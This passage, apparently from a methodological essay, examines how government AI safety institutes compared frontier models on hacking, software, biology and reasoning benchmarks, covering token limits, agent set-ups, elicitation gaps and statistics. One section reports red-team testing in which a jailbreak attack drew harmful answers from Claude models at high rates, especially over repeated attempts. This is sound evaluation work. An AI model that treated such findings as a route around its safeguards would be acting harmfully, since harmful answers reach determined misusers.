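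UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the point to other kinds of work in 2026. Across seven benchmarks, tests with fixed limits consistently understated what agents could do, and raising the limits increased success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Tasks that take human experts longer also required more tokens, so a limit is most likely to cut off the longest tasks.

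Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. This is the most important finding for a comparison with reference models, because giving every model the same fixed limit lowers the new model's score more than the reference models' scores and so understates the gap between them. o1's curve in December fits this pattern, but one model on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule. The 2026 studies are stronger evidence.

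More attempts and longer attempts also have different effects on success, according to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML. In its full evaluation, each model made five runs at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Each model would use almost 27 billion tokens if every run reached the limit.

In the same paper, a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at one million tokens, was enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Evaluators limited to a small token budget may therefore still be able to tell which of two generations is stronger, even when the budget is far too small to show what the stronger one can do. A small budget is less useful for predicting whether a new model can complete a task that no earlier model could, which the paper describes as difficult.

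### Equal messages, unequal costs

The institutes gave the models in each test the same number of attempts and messages, but the cost of these differed between models. One model may write a short command where another first writes pages of reasoning, and companies charge different prices per token. In November, US AISI and UK AISI did not consider differences in cost. In December, they wrote that their tests "mostly do not control for such costs".

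The Cybench results show how much this could matter. On average, o1 solved 34.5% of the challenges in one attempt. Upgraded Sonnet solved 29.8% in one attempt and 35% when given ten. If one attempt with o1 cost as much as ten with upgraded Sonnet, a user could solve about the same share of challenges with either model for the same money. If an attempt cost the same with either model, o1 would be the better buy. The December report doesn't include the cost of an attempt, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

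The models did not get fully equal time either. The December report's 120-minute limit on MLAgentBench counted only the time that tools spent running, so a model could take much longer than others to produce each message without using up any of its allowance. This hardly matters to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, but it could matter to an attacker who needs to act before a victim fixes a flaw.

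UK AISI has since switched to token limits, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the hacking tests it reported on in May 2026. Tokens are a fairer unit than messages because a model can no longer gain by putting more reasoning into each message. But a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model. A spending limit would come closest to the constraint a user or attacker faces, but prices change, so a comparison based on them would soon be out of date.

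Evaluators can compare models across a range of limits instead of choosing one in advance. Noam Brown, an AI researcher, proposed at ICML in 2026 that they plot each model's performance against computing power. He argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that a single number hides trends that matter for both capability and safety. The 2024 message curves were an early version of this approach. With a record of the tokens used in each attempt, US AISI could have drawn similar curves for tokens and estimated the cost from the prices at the time.

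The obstacle is that the longest runs are expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. Evaluators can free up money for these runs by giving some tasks fewer attempts than others. On Cybench, for example, ten attempts at a challenge that every model solves every time are mostly wasted. In 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

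### One common set-up or the best set-up for each model

The institutes built one basic agent design for all models and added fixes for o1's problems with tools. They could instead have looked for the best design for each model and compared the results, which can also be fair but measures something different.

A **common set-up** shows what happens when someone replaces one model with another and changes nothing else, as many companies do when a new version comes out. It is also cheaper, and it gives evaluators less room to influence the result, because they can't give one model more help than another without changing the shared design. However, that design may suit some models better than others.

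Zhang and colleagues tried four agent designs with the two strongest models in their study. Compared with the basic command-line agent, adding web search or a fuller version of the terminal improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results but worsened GPT-4o's. Giving both models the basic agent would therefore understate what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, and giving both web search would understate what GPT-4o could do. No single design shows both models at their best, and the size of the gap between them depends on which design is used.

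Using the **best set-up for each model** shows how much a skilled and patient user could get out of each one, which is closer to the question of marginal risk. An attacker who already uses an older model will have found tools and prompts that work well with it, so a test that gives the older model a worse set-up overstates the new model's improvement. This approach takes more work, and evaluators can't be sure they have found the best set-up. If they search harder for a good set-up for one model than for another, that also makes the comparison unfair.

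For a release decision, testing each model with its own best set-up gives a better comparison, provided that evaluators put real effort into the strongest reference model too. A common set-up is more useful for tracking progress over several years, where stable conditions matter most. Evaluators with limited time can start with a common set-up for every model, then improve it separately for the new model and its strongest rival. If the gap between those two stays about the same, the common set-up probably did not cause it.

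## Drawing out each model's ability equally well

A test may bring out more of one model's ability than another's, even when both use the same agent, tools and limits. For example, one model may follow the agent's tool instructions from the start, while the other wastes attempts on badly formatted commands. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model could do with good elicitation and what the test recorded. A comparison is accurate only if the two models' gaps are about the same size.

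### The arithmetic of the gap

For each model:

recorded score = ability − elicitation gap

Subtracting the reference model's score from the new model's gives:

recorded difference = true difference − (new model's gap − reference model's gap)

Suppose that, with good elicitation, a new model would solve 70% of a set of tasks and a reference model would solve 60%, a true difference of 10 percentage points. The table shows what a test would record with three invented pairs of gaps.

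| Case | New model's gap | Reference model's gap | Recorded scores, new v. reference | Recorded difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 15 | 15 | 55% v. 45% | +10 |
| Larger gap for the reference model | 10 | 25 | 60% v. 35% | +25 |
| Larger gap for the new model | 25 | 10 | 45% v. 50% | −5 |

With equal gaps, the recorded difference is correct but both scores are 15 points too low, so even a fair comparison would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the new model could solve 60% of the tasks. When the reference model has the larger gap, the new model's recorded lead is more than twice its true lead. The new model appears worse than the reference model, although it is better, when its own gap is the larger one.

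Poor elicitation can only make a model's score too low, whereas chance can push it either way, and cheating or having seen the tasks in training can make it too high. But poor elicitation can make the difference between two models' scores too large or too small, and the scores alone don't show which. To judge that, a reader has to know how the evaluators built their agents and which models they used to tune them.

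"Ability" also has to be defined for a stated level of effort, such as what a skilled user could get out of the model in a month, because nobody knows the most a model could ever do. Spending equal effort on each model can still leave different gaps between measured performance and ability. A week of adjusting prompts may close most of the gap for a model the evaluators know well, but very little of it for a new model with an unfamiliar fault.

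The subtraction also works less well near the ends of the scale, as in UK AISI's machine-learning tests, because a score close to zero cannot fall much.

### November: agents tuned to the two Sonnets

For the November report, US AISI and UK AISI optimised their agents particularly for upgraded Sonnet and June Sonnet. They argued this helps produce a "conservative estimate" of whether upgraded Sonnet might be significantly better than the reference models at tasks that could cause harm.

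The estimate is conservative because its errors probably make the new model look more advanced than it is. GPT-4o and o1-preview were tested with agents built around other models, so the tests probably understated their abilities more than upgraded Sonnet's and inflated any lead it had over them. When testing for dangerous new capabilities, overstating a lead is safer than hiding one, because an apparent lead prompts evaluators to look again.

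The agent favoured upgraded Sonnet, which makes some of the November results more convincing than others. On Cybench, upgraded Sonnet solved slightly fewer challenges than o1-preview in ten attempts. A better set-up for o1-preview would probably have put it further ahead, so it is fairly safe to conclude that upgraded Sonnet was not well ahead of o1-preview on this test. Upgraded Sonnet's 12-point lead over GPT-4o in general reasoning is less convincing, because an agent designed for GPT-4o might have narrowed it.

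The tuning doesn't make the comparison with June Sonnet conservative, because the agents suited both versions. If upgraded Sonnet had a new skill that the agents didn't use, the tests would understate the improvement. If staff spent most of their time on the new version, the tests could overstate it. June Sonnet was the best reference model in most of the November tests, so the argument that the results are conservative doesn't apply to many of the headline comparisons.

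### Finding part of the gap

Nobody can measure the whole gap between a model's measured performance and its ability, but fixing a fault in the testing reveals part of it. After the full run of hacking challenges in November, UK AISI found two serious errors in its agent. The Python tool was timing out because of changes to the testing system, and the agent was mishandling the target machine's name. According to US AISI and UK AISI, fixing these errors raised performance, which suggested that further improvements might be possible.

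In some attempts, the model had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. UK AISI's staff identified these attempts by hand and counted them as correct. Marking them wrong would have confused a misunderstanding about formatting with a lack of hacking ability.

UK AISI checked its software and reasoning tests less closely. In both exercises, staff did not read every attempt at the tasks that take an expert less than four hours, and a small formatting error could cause a successful attempt to be scored as a failure. In November, UK AISI also thought it might have recorded some technical failures as failures by the agent. These problems affect the comparison if they happened more often with one model than another, and the reports don't contain enough information to check whether they did.

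In its November biology tests, US AISI asked models questions about DNA and protein sequences both with and without access to Python. Upgraded Sonnet was significantly worse than human experts without tools, but with them it did slightly better than the experts and outperformed every reference model. US AISI reported a significant gain from tools for upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, but did not mention one for June Sonnet or GPT-4o. Access to Python therefore probably changed the gaps between the models as well as their scores. On the cloning questions, the same tools had no clear effect.

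To investigate why upgraded Sonnet had failed at some hacking tasks, UK AISI staff also gave it hints or corrected it during an attempt. In one task, the model consistently found two of three security flaws but could not complete the central part of the attack, even with more hints. In another, it failed to write a working program even after staff had given it the right strategy and an outline of the code. In a third, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out.

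These look like real limits on ability, because this kind of help should have been enough to get past a confusing prompt. However, the November report describes this probing only for the upgraded Sonnet. The probing gives readers more confidence in that model's low scores on harder tasks, but it doesn't show whether the reference models failed for similar reasons.

### December: an early version of o1

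In December, the tests may have understated the new model's ability more than Upgraded Sonnet's. US AISI and UK AISI had adapted their agents to the early o1's faults in calling tools and formatting output, but they cautioned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests. They made no claims about other versions of o1. Upgraded Sonnet was by then a finished product, and the institutes had already spent time fitting agents to it.

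UK AISI's agent for software and reasoning tasks may have put o1 at a disadvantage. Staff ran the practice tasks on upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o and fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working, but did not adjust the agent further to raise scores. These runs would not have revealed a fault that occurred only with o1. The institutes may have found some of o1's faults in other trials, but they don't mention any trial runs on o1 when describing this agent.

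The most suspicious result is o1's 24% in Bugged Tools, the test of noticing faulty tool output. o1-preview scored 73%. Bugged Tools is one of 14 equally weighted families of tasks that take an expert less than an hour, so it is easy to recalculate the average without it. o1's scores in the 14 families add up to 777, and the new average is:

(777 − 24) ÷ 13 ≈ 57.9

The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

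| Short tasks, single attempts | o1 | o1-preview | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugged Tools | 24% | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 families | 55.5% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| Average without Bugged Tools | 57.9% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.4% |

o1's average score is about two points below upgraded Sonnet's if Bugged Tools is included, and just over one point above it if not. o1-preview has the highest average either way. These differences are much smaller than each average's standard error of seven or eight points, so neither ranking is reliable.

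US AISI and UK AISI did not explain o1's low score in this family. With 1,000 tasks and ten attempts at each, chance is not a plausible explanation. A basic lack of ability would be surprising, because GPT-4o, usually the weakest of the models, had scored 52% on a smaller version of this family in November. The early version's trouble with tools may have lowered the score, in which case the score is weak evidence about the o1 that OpenAI released. o1 also did worse than the other three models on tasks that involve building a small web service. The others succeeded every time, while o1 succeeded in 80% of single attempts and solved every task at least once in ten attempts, which looks more like an occasional slip than an inability to do the work.

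Alternatively, o1 may have been worse at noticing errors. In Agent Corrections, where the model looks for a mistake in a written record, o1 scored 40% and o1-preview scored 80%. Tool-calling faults seem less likely to explain this result, because the main difficulty is reading the record. Both explanations could be partly right. One could find out by reading a sample of o1's failed attempts and counting how many failed because of a badly formed command.

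The recalculation shows how much the ranking depends on one family, but it does not make the ranking more accurate, because dropping a family whose result looks odd is not a fair way to correct a score. Someone who wanted upgraded Sonnet to look better could instead drop Hypothesis Testing, where o1 led it by 84% to 51%. Upgraded Sonnet would then lead the overall average by about five points.

### Reading leads and deficits

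If o1's scores fell further short of its real ability than the reference models' scores did, its leads are more trustworthy than its deficits. On Cybench, any faults that remained after US AISI adapted its agent would have lowered o1's score, so, leaving chance aside, its true lead was probably at least the ten points recorded.

o1's deficits are harder to interpret. On UK AISI's non-expert hacking challenges, o1 finished 11 points behind upgraded Sonnet. But UK AISI used only one type of agent, did not specialise it further for o1 on individual tasks, and wrote that it lacked the time to assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities. The deficit is therefore weak evidence that o1 was less capable at hacking. In November, the agents had favoured upgraded Sonnet over GPT-4o and o1-preview, so Sonnet's deficits against those two models were more trustworthy than its leads.

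METR's tests of the same generation of models show that models can be compared without knowing the limit of their abilities. METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller model, on its own tasks in autonomy and AI research. It found that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. Two models can have similar scores even if one or both could do much better than testing has shown.

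METR reported that it had tested GPT-4o on 77 tasks in 30 families, using what it called a simple agent scaffold. A simple scaffold makes it easier to run many models in the same way, but it also leaves more room for a user with a better scaffold to get higher performance than the test recorded. When METR later tested o1, it also had an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, so a second evaluator's score would not necessarily have established what the finished model could do.

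### Attacks tuned to an older model

Tests of safeguards also have an elicitation gap. They are meant to measure how often a determined attacker could get a model to answer harmful requests, so an attack poorly suited to the model makes its safeguards look stronger than they are.

UK AISI tuned its main attack on June Sonnet. On the public set of requests, the attack got 77.8% compliance from upgraded Sonnet, about 21 points less than the 98.7% it got from June Sonnet. The drop could have come from better safeguards, from the attack being tuned to the earlier model, or from both. UK AISI did not retune the attack on upgraded Sonnet to see how much of the drop would disappear, so the published rates can't separate the two causes.

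The drop would have mattered little to an attacker willing to try each request five times. When UK AISI counted a request as successful if upgraded Sonnet complied at least once in five attempts, the model's rate rose to 97.8%. The older June Sonnet's rate on this measure could have been at most 2.2 points higher, since it can't exceed 100%.

The difference shrank less on a private set of requests about criminal activity. June Sonnet complied with 97.1% of these requests in single attempts. Upgraded Sonnet complied with 71.8% in single attempts and 85.3% within five, still at least 11.8 points below June Sonnet. Upgraded Sonnet's safeguards may have been better for these requests, or the attack may have been a poor fit, since UK AISI had designed its attacks for technical questions, which were less common in the private set.

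UK AISI also checked whether the attack made the model less capable, because a model that complies but gives useless answers is less dangerous than its compliance rate suggests. Upgraded Sonnet answered 60.6% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack hardly affected its ability.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. Imperfect attacks are enough to support this conclusion, since better ones could only have raised the compliance rates. But to properly assess whether the upgrade had improved the safeguards, UK AISI would have needed an equally well-tuned attack for each model, because this requires comparing them.

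### How token limits create unequal gaps

Giving every model the same token limit can also produce unequal gaps. The technical study behind UK AISI's 2026 findings on computing power, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measured this directly. It compared three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

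All six models used the same basic agent and took the same five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one condition, the agent reported whether the model's answer was right (or gave a partial score in the medical benchmark). In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run became too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept repeating itself. The researchers added existing data from two of UK AISI's hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

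The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically use and the budget in the study. For the two software benchmarks, the starting budget is the upper end of the typical range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, tokens | Study's budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
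| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the variation around the average gain is almost as large as the gain itself. The typical budget therefore seems to understate some models' ability much more than others'. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier while later models generally kept improving, so a comparison at one million tokens would understate the later models' progress over the oldest two. However, the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, which weakens this evidence.

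The gains on the software benchmarks are small compared with the rise of about 25% that UK AISI reported for software engineering, but the two start from different token budgets. UK AISI measured the increase from one million tokens to ten million, while the table starts from the much larger budgets that some published evaluations already allow. How much ability a token limit hides depends on how high the limit is, so no single correction works for every benchmark.

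McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models had improved. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five of the six, but needed fewer tokens to do so on only four. A tight token limit therefore lowers scores most on harder tasks, which often need long runs and account for much of the newer models' progress.

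Some restrictions may hurt older models more than newer ones. The researchers also compared using a fixed number of tokens for one long run with splitting them across ten shorter runs, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but it tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Cutting runs short may therefore widen a new model's gap, while allowing only one attempt may widen an older model's gap. Each of these trends is based on only six models.

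UK AISI calculated how token limits affect the apparent speed of progress in hacking. It estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Across models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the trend is exponential, that shortens the doubling time by more than a third. UK AISI estimated that a run at the higher limit cost only around $10 on average.

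These are averages, and UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A drop like o1's in Bugged Tools therefore does not prove that the set-up was faulty, but this one is large enough to be worth investigating.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same token budgets, over a wide range, to see whether a difference grows or shrinks as the models get more tokens. But they used one simple agent and describe their results as a lower bound, and they note that comparable conditions don't guarantee that a test brings out everything a model can do. For example, matching the budgets would not have fixed o1's faulty tool calls.

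### Checking whether the gaps are similar

Evaluators can read the same number of failed attempts from each model and sort them by cause to estimate how much more the test understates one model's ability than the other's. Suppose a new model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a reference model solves 60, and a reviewer finds that faults in the set-up caused 15 of the new model's 50 failures but only four of the reference model's 40. If both models would have solved those tasks without the faults, the scores would be 65 and 64, and the reference model's ten-point lead would disappear. Repairing the faults could add at most that much on those tasks, because a model that gets past a formatting error may still fail at the next step.

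Publishing scores from before and after a repair would also help. For the December report, US AISI and UK AISI published only the rerun's results. If the second round of repairs had raised o1's scores by ten points, readers would have had good reason to expect that a third might raise them further. A rise of half a point would have suggested that the remaining faults mattered less, at least those of the kinds staff knew how to fix.

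Trial runs should include every model in the final comparison, since a fault may appear with only one of them. Likewise, if a small hint lets the new model solve a task it had failed, evaluators should give the reference model the same hint before treating the success as a new capability.

Evaluators will rarely have time to do all of this for every model. They may have had months with a reference model but only a short time with a new one, so their tests will often understate the new model's ability more, unless they tune their agents mainly to it, as the institutes did in November. When a new model scores slightly below an older one after a short test, the first thing to check is whether its failures came from the set-up.

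## Checking whether a difference is larger than chance

Even when a test draws out every model's ability equally well, one model may score higher only because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and upgraded Sonnet solved 14. Three common calculations give three different answers about whether o1's lead is larger than chance.

### What the error bars cover

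US AISI and UK AISI gave each score a standard error. In December, they replaced N, the number of tasks, with N−1 in the formula, which corrects for the way a small sample slightly understates the spread of task scores. With 40 tasks, this raises o1's standard error from 7.9 to 8.0 points. With 13 tasks, it would raise the standard error of a 46% score from 13.8 to 14.4 points.

The charts in both reports show one standard error above and below each score. If chance errors follow a bell curve, a range that wide contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Many readers are used to 95% ranges, which are about twice as wide. For o1 on Cybench, the 95% range runs from 29% to 61%.

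NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "true value". **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of questions gives a valid range for generalized accuracy. That range is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary randomly.

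The comparisons in the 2024 reports were meant to apply beyond the specific tasks tested. For Cybench, US AISI wanted to estimate how each model would do on new challenges of the same type.

The formula treats the tasks as random draws from a large pool. Cybench's challenges came from only four competitions, and challenges from the same competition may require the same skills. If so, 40 of them give less information than 40 unrelated challenges, and the reported standard errors are too small. The standard errors also leave out the effect of the agent's design.

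### o1 against upgraded Sonnet

The simplest way to compare the two models is to combine their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11.0 points

o1's lead of 10 points is smaller than this. The 95% range for the difference runs from about −12 to +32 points, so on this calculation upgraded Sonnet could easily have been the better model.

Both models attempted the same 40 challenges, so much of the luck was shared. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference roughly unchanged. The method above would be right only if each model had attempted its own set. Most AI benchmarks also give every model the same questions, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes unpaired data as uncommon in AI evaluation.

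A **paired comparison** uses the difference on each challenge. It counts +1 if only o1 solved the challenge, −1 if only upgraded Sonnet did, and 0 if both or neither did. o1 solved all 14 of upgraded Sonnet's challenges and four others, which gives four +1s and 36 zeros:

average difference = 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10

standard deviation = √(0.10 − 0.10²) = 0.30

standard error = 0.30 ÷ √39 ≈ 0.048

The lead is still 10 points, but its standard error is now 4.8 points instead of 11. The 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 19.4 points, which just excludes zero. The standard error is smaller because the two models' results are strongly correlated (0.81). The same calculation applies to o1-preview, which also solved 14 challenges, all of them among o1's 18.

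The third method, an exact sign test, ignores the 36 challenges on which the models had the same result. It assumes that when only one model solves a challenge, either model is equally likely to be the one. Four such challenges would then all go to the same model as often as four coin tosses all land the same way:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

A result this lopsided would occur one time in eight even if neither model had an advantage. Researchers conventionally require a probability below one in 20 (p < 0.05), so o1's lead is not statistically significant.

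### Why the answers differ

The paired standard error and the sign test use the same four challenges, but the standard error relies on an approximation that works badly with so few. When every task on which the two models' results differ favours the same model, the lead divided by its paired standard error is roughly the square root of the number of those tasks. Four such tasks are enough to reach two standard errors, whether the benchmark has 40 tasks or 4,000. The sign test requires six to reach the 5% level, because five out of five gives p = 0.06.

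The approximation also relies too heavily on the observed pattern. Upgraded Sonnet solved no challenge that o1 missed, so the formula assumes there are almost no such challenges in the wider pool. The first row of the table shows the real result. The next two rows are hypothetical and keep o1's 10-point lead but add challenges that only upgraded Sonnet solved.

| Solved only by o1 | Solved only by upgraded Sonnet | o1's lead | Paired standard error | Sign test, p |
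|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 points | 4.8 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 points | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 points | 7.0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 points | 5.0 | 0.63 |

The last row gives the result if o1 had failed "noisy-crc" and "motp", each of which it solved only once in ten attempts. Upgraded Sonnet solved "motp" but not "noisy-crc". A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so o1 could easily have failed either task.

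In a similar case from UK AISI's tests, o1 failed a challenge called "my first pwnie" in all ten attempts, while each version of Sonnet solved it once. Pass@10 counts this as a failure for o1 and a success for both Sonnets, although the models may have been equally likely to solve it.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the usual formulas for error bars on small benchmarks. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which lets statisticians treat the average of many observations as following a bell curve. They say the resulting error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually far too small for specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred. Cybench has 40 challenges, and only four of them separate o1 from upgraded Sonnet.

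They recommend several alternatives, including Bayesian methods. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a stated assumption about what was plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose an evaluator begins with no view about how often o1 wins when only one of the two models solves a challenge, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After four wins out of four, the probability that o1 wins more than half the time is:

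1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

A more sceptical evaluator might start as though eight earlier challenges had split evenly between the models, which would make the probability about 87%. Both evaluators would favour o1, but the choice of prior changes the probability by ten percentage points, which is a lot for a published finding.

The unpaired calculation should carry little weight because it ignores that the models took the same test. The other methods indicate that o1 was probably better than upgraded Sonnet at challenges like these, but not precisely how much better. The sign test is a good reason not to call the lead established.

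### What the four challenges have in common

Three of the four were the cryptography challenges that only o1 solved, and another reference model had solved the fourth. Outside cryptography, o1's lead over upgraded Sonnet was therefore at most one challenge out of 25.

This could mean that o1 was specifically better at cryptography, which involves a lot of mathematical reasoning. But Cybench contains a lot of cryptography to begin with. The reference models left 25 challenges unsolved, and 12 of those were in that category. If o1 had solved three of the 25 at random, the chance that all three would be cryptography is:

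(12/25) × (11/24) × (10/23) ≈ 0.10

So the pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence. It still matters for interpreting the overall result. If o1's advantage was confined to cryptography, a benchmark with half as much cryptography would have shown about half the lead, and an attacker trying to break into a website would have gained little from the new model.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

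Suppose two models take separate sets of tasks and score 45% and 35%. For the 10-point difference to equal two standard errors, its standard error has to be 5 points:

N = (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² = 190

That is almost five times the size of Cybench. Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed considerably, depending on how often the models differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, with the better model ahead on 15% and the other on 5%, 76 tasks are needed. If they differ on only 10%, all in the same direction, as o1 and upgraded Sonnet did, the number falls to 36, although an estimate based on such a one-sided pattern is too low.

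Even 190 tasks would often be too few, because a true difference of exactly 10 points will measure below 10 about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, an evaluator needs about 370 tasks without pairing, or about 150 with pairing if the models' results differ on 20% of them. Detecting a 5-point lead takes roughly four times as many tasks.

UK AISI's apprentice-level scores rest on far fewer challenges. In December there were 13, so each was worth 7.7 points. A score of 46% had a standard error of about 14 points, and the difference between two such scores had a standard error of about 20 points if they are treated as independent. Even in a paired comparison, passing a sign test would have required one model to solve six challenges that the other missed and miss none that the other solved.

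The November scores at this level, 36% for upgraded Sonnet and 29% for June Sonnet, would fit five and four successes out of 14. The seven-point lead in the summary would then come from a single challenge. A difference that small probably can't show whether the upgrade improved hacking skills, only that it didn't transform them.

UK AISI also divided the challenges by skill. On non-expert challenges in network operations, o1 scored 60% and upgraded Sonnet 70%. On non-expert challenges that test mastery of operating systems, o1 scored 60% and upgraded Sonnet 72%. US AISI and UK AISI pointed out that many challenges count towards both skills. Because one failure can lower both scores, the two gaps are not fully separate evidence that o1 was slightly weaker.

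More attempts per task make each task's score more reliable, but they don't make up for having too few tasks. A hierarchical model can improve the estimates without more attempts. It estimates the success rates of all the tasks together, using results from the whole set to help interpret a result such as one success in ten on a single task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested such a model for estimating Pass@N. With five attempts per task, its estimates closely followed those from 80 attempts. This method could have given a better estimate for "noisy-crc", but it could not have shown US AISI how o1 would do on a type of challenge missing from Cybench.

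### The best of several noisy scores

Comparing a new model with the "best reference model" makes the new model look slightly weaker than it is, because the highest score among the reference models is often partly due to chance.

The effect is largest when the reference models are equally able. Suppose that four of them would each solve 35% of challenges like Cybench's in the long run, that each score has a standard error of 7.6 points, and that any two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The highest of four independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the middle, so the best reference score will be too high by about:

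1.03 × 7.6 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.5 points

A new model with the same ability would therefore trail the "best reference model" by 3.5 points on average. With 13 tasks, three references and the same correlation, it would trail by about 5 points. The real bias in the December Cybench comparison was probably smaller, because GPT-4o was clearly weaker than the others and so had little chance of coming first.

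This bias is a problem for a safety test because it can hide a real increase in dangerous ability. In November, tuning the agents to the two Sonnets probably biased the results in the opposite direction, but nobody has measured either bias, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by naming the strongest reference model before the test, based on earlier results. They can also use half the tasks to pick the best reference and the other half to compare it with the new model, though this leaves fewer tasks for the comparison. The easiest solution is to publish the difference from every reference model, with a standard error for each.

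Making many comparisons raises the risk of false alarms. If an evaluator makes six independent comparisons between equally able models and accepts any result with p below 0.05, the chance that at least one will look significant is about one in four. UK AISI says its hierarchical Bayesian framework, HiBayES, can compare several models or benchmarks without a separate statistical correction. A hierarchical model pulls extreme scores towards the average, so a lucky result has less influence. The size of this adjustment depends on the statistical model's assumptions, which evaluators should publish with the estimates.

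### "Within margin of error" does not mean equal

UK AISI wrote in December that o1 performed "within margin of error" of the best reference models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both versions of Sonnet had scores inside o1's error bars. The phrase fairly describes the results, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the models were equally capable.

A small test has a wide margin of error, so it often can't distinguish between models that are very different. The summary of the December report gives both o1 and upgraded Sonnet 46% on the 13 apprentice-level challenges. If their scores are treated as independent, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −40 to +40 percentage points. The tie is therefore compatible with o1 being far more capable than upgraded Sonnet, or far less.

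Overlap between error bars is also a poor guide to whether two models differ. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the models' intervals do not overlap. This cautious rule guards against false claims of progress, but it misses many real differences. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is already about 0.006. The rule misses more real differences when the models took the same tasks, because the error bars don't account for the pairing. On Cybench, the bars for o1 and the upgraded Sonnet overlap even at one standard error, although the paired lead is twice its own standard error.

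To show that two models are about equal, an evaluator has to reverse the usual test. A standard test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. An **equivalence test** assumes there is an important difference and looks for evidence that there isn't. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any scores, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision.
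2. Run both models on the same tasks and calculate the average difference and its paired standard error.
3. Calculate a 90% range, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the difference. (It is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error at each end.)
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

With a margin of 10 points, the apprentice-level tie falls far short of showing that the models perform about equally well, since the unpaired 90% range extends about 33 points on each side of zero. Nobody outside UK AISI can calculate the paired range because it did not publish results for each challenge. The Cybench results don't show that the models are within 10 points of each other either, since the range for o1's lead is about 2 to 18 points. They are only weak evidence either that o1 was better or that any advantage was too small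 to matter.

A government worried about misuse may need only one half of the test, because it wants to rule out that the new model is much more capable than existing ones and does not mind if the new model is worse. In that case, only the upper end of the range has to fall below the margin.

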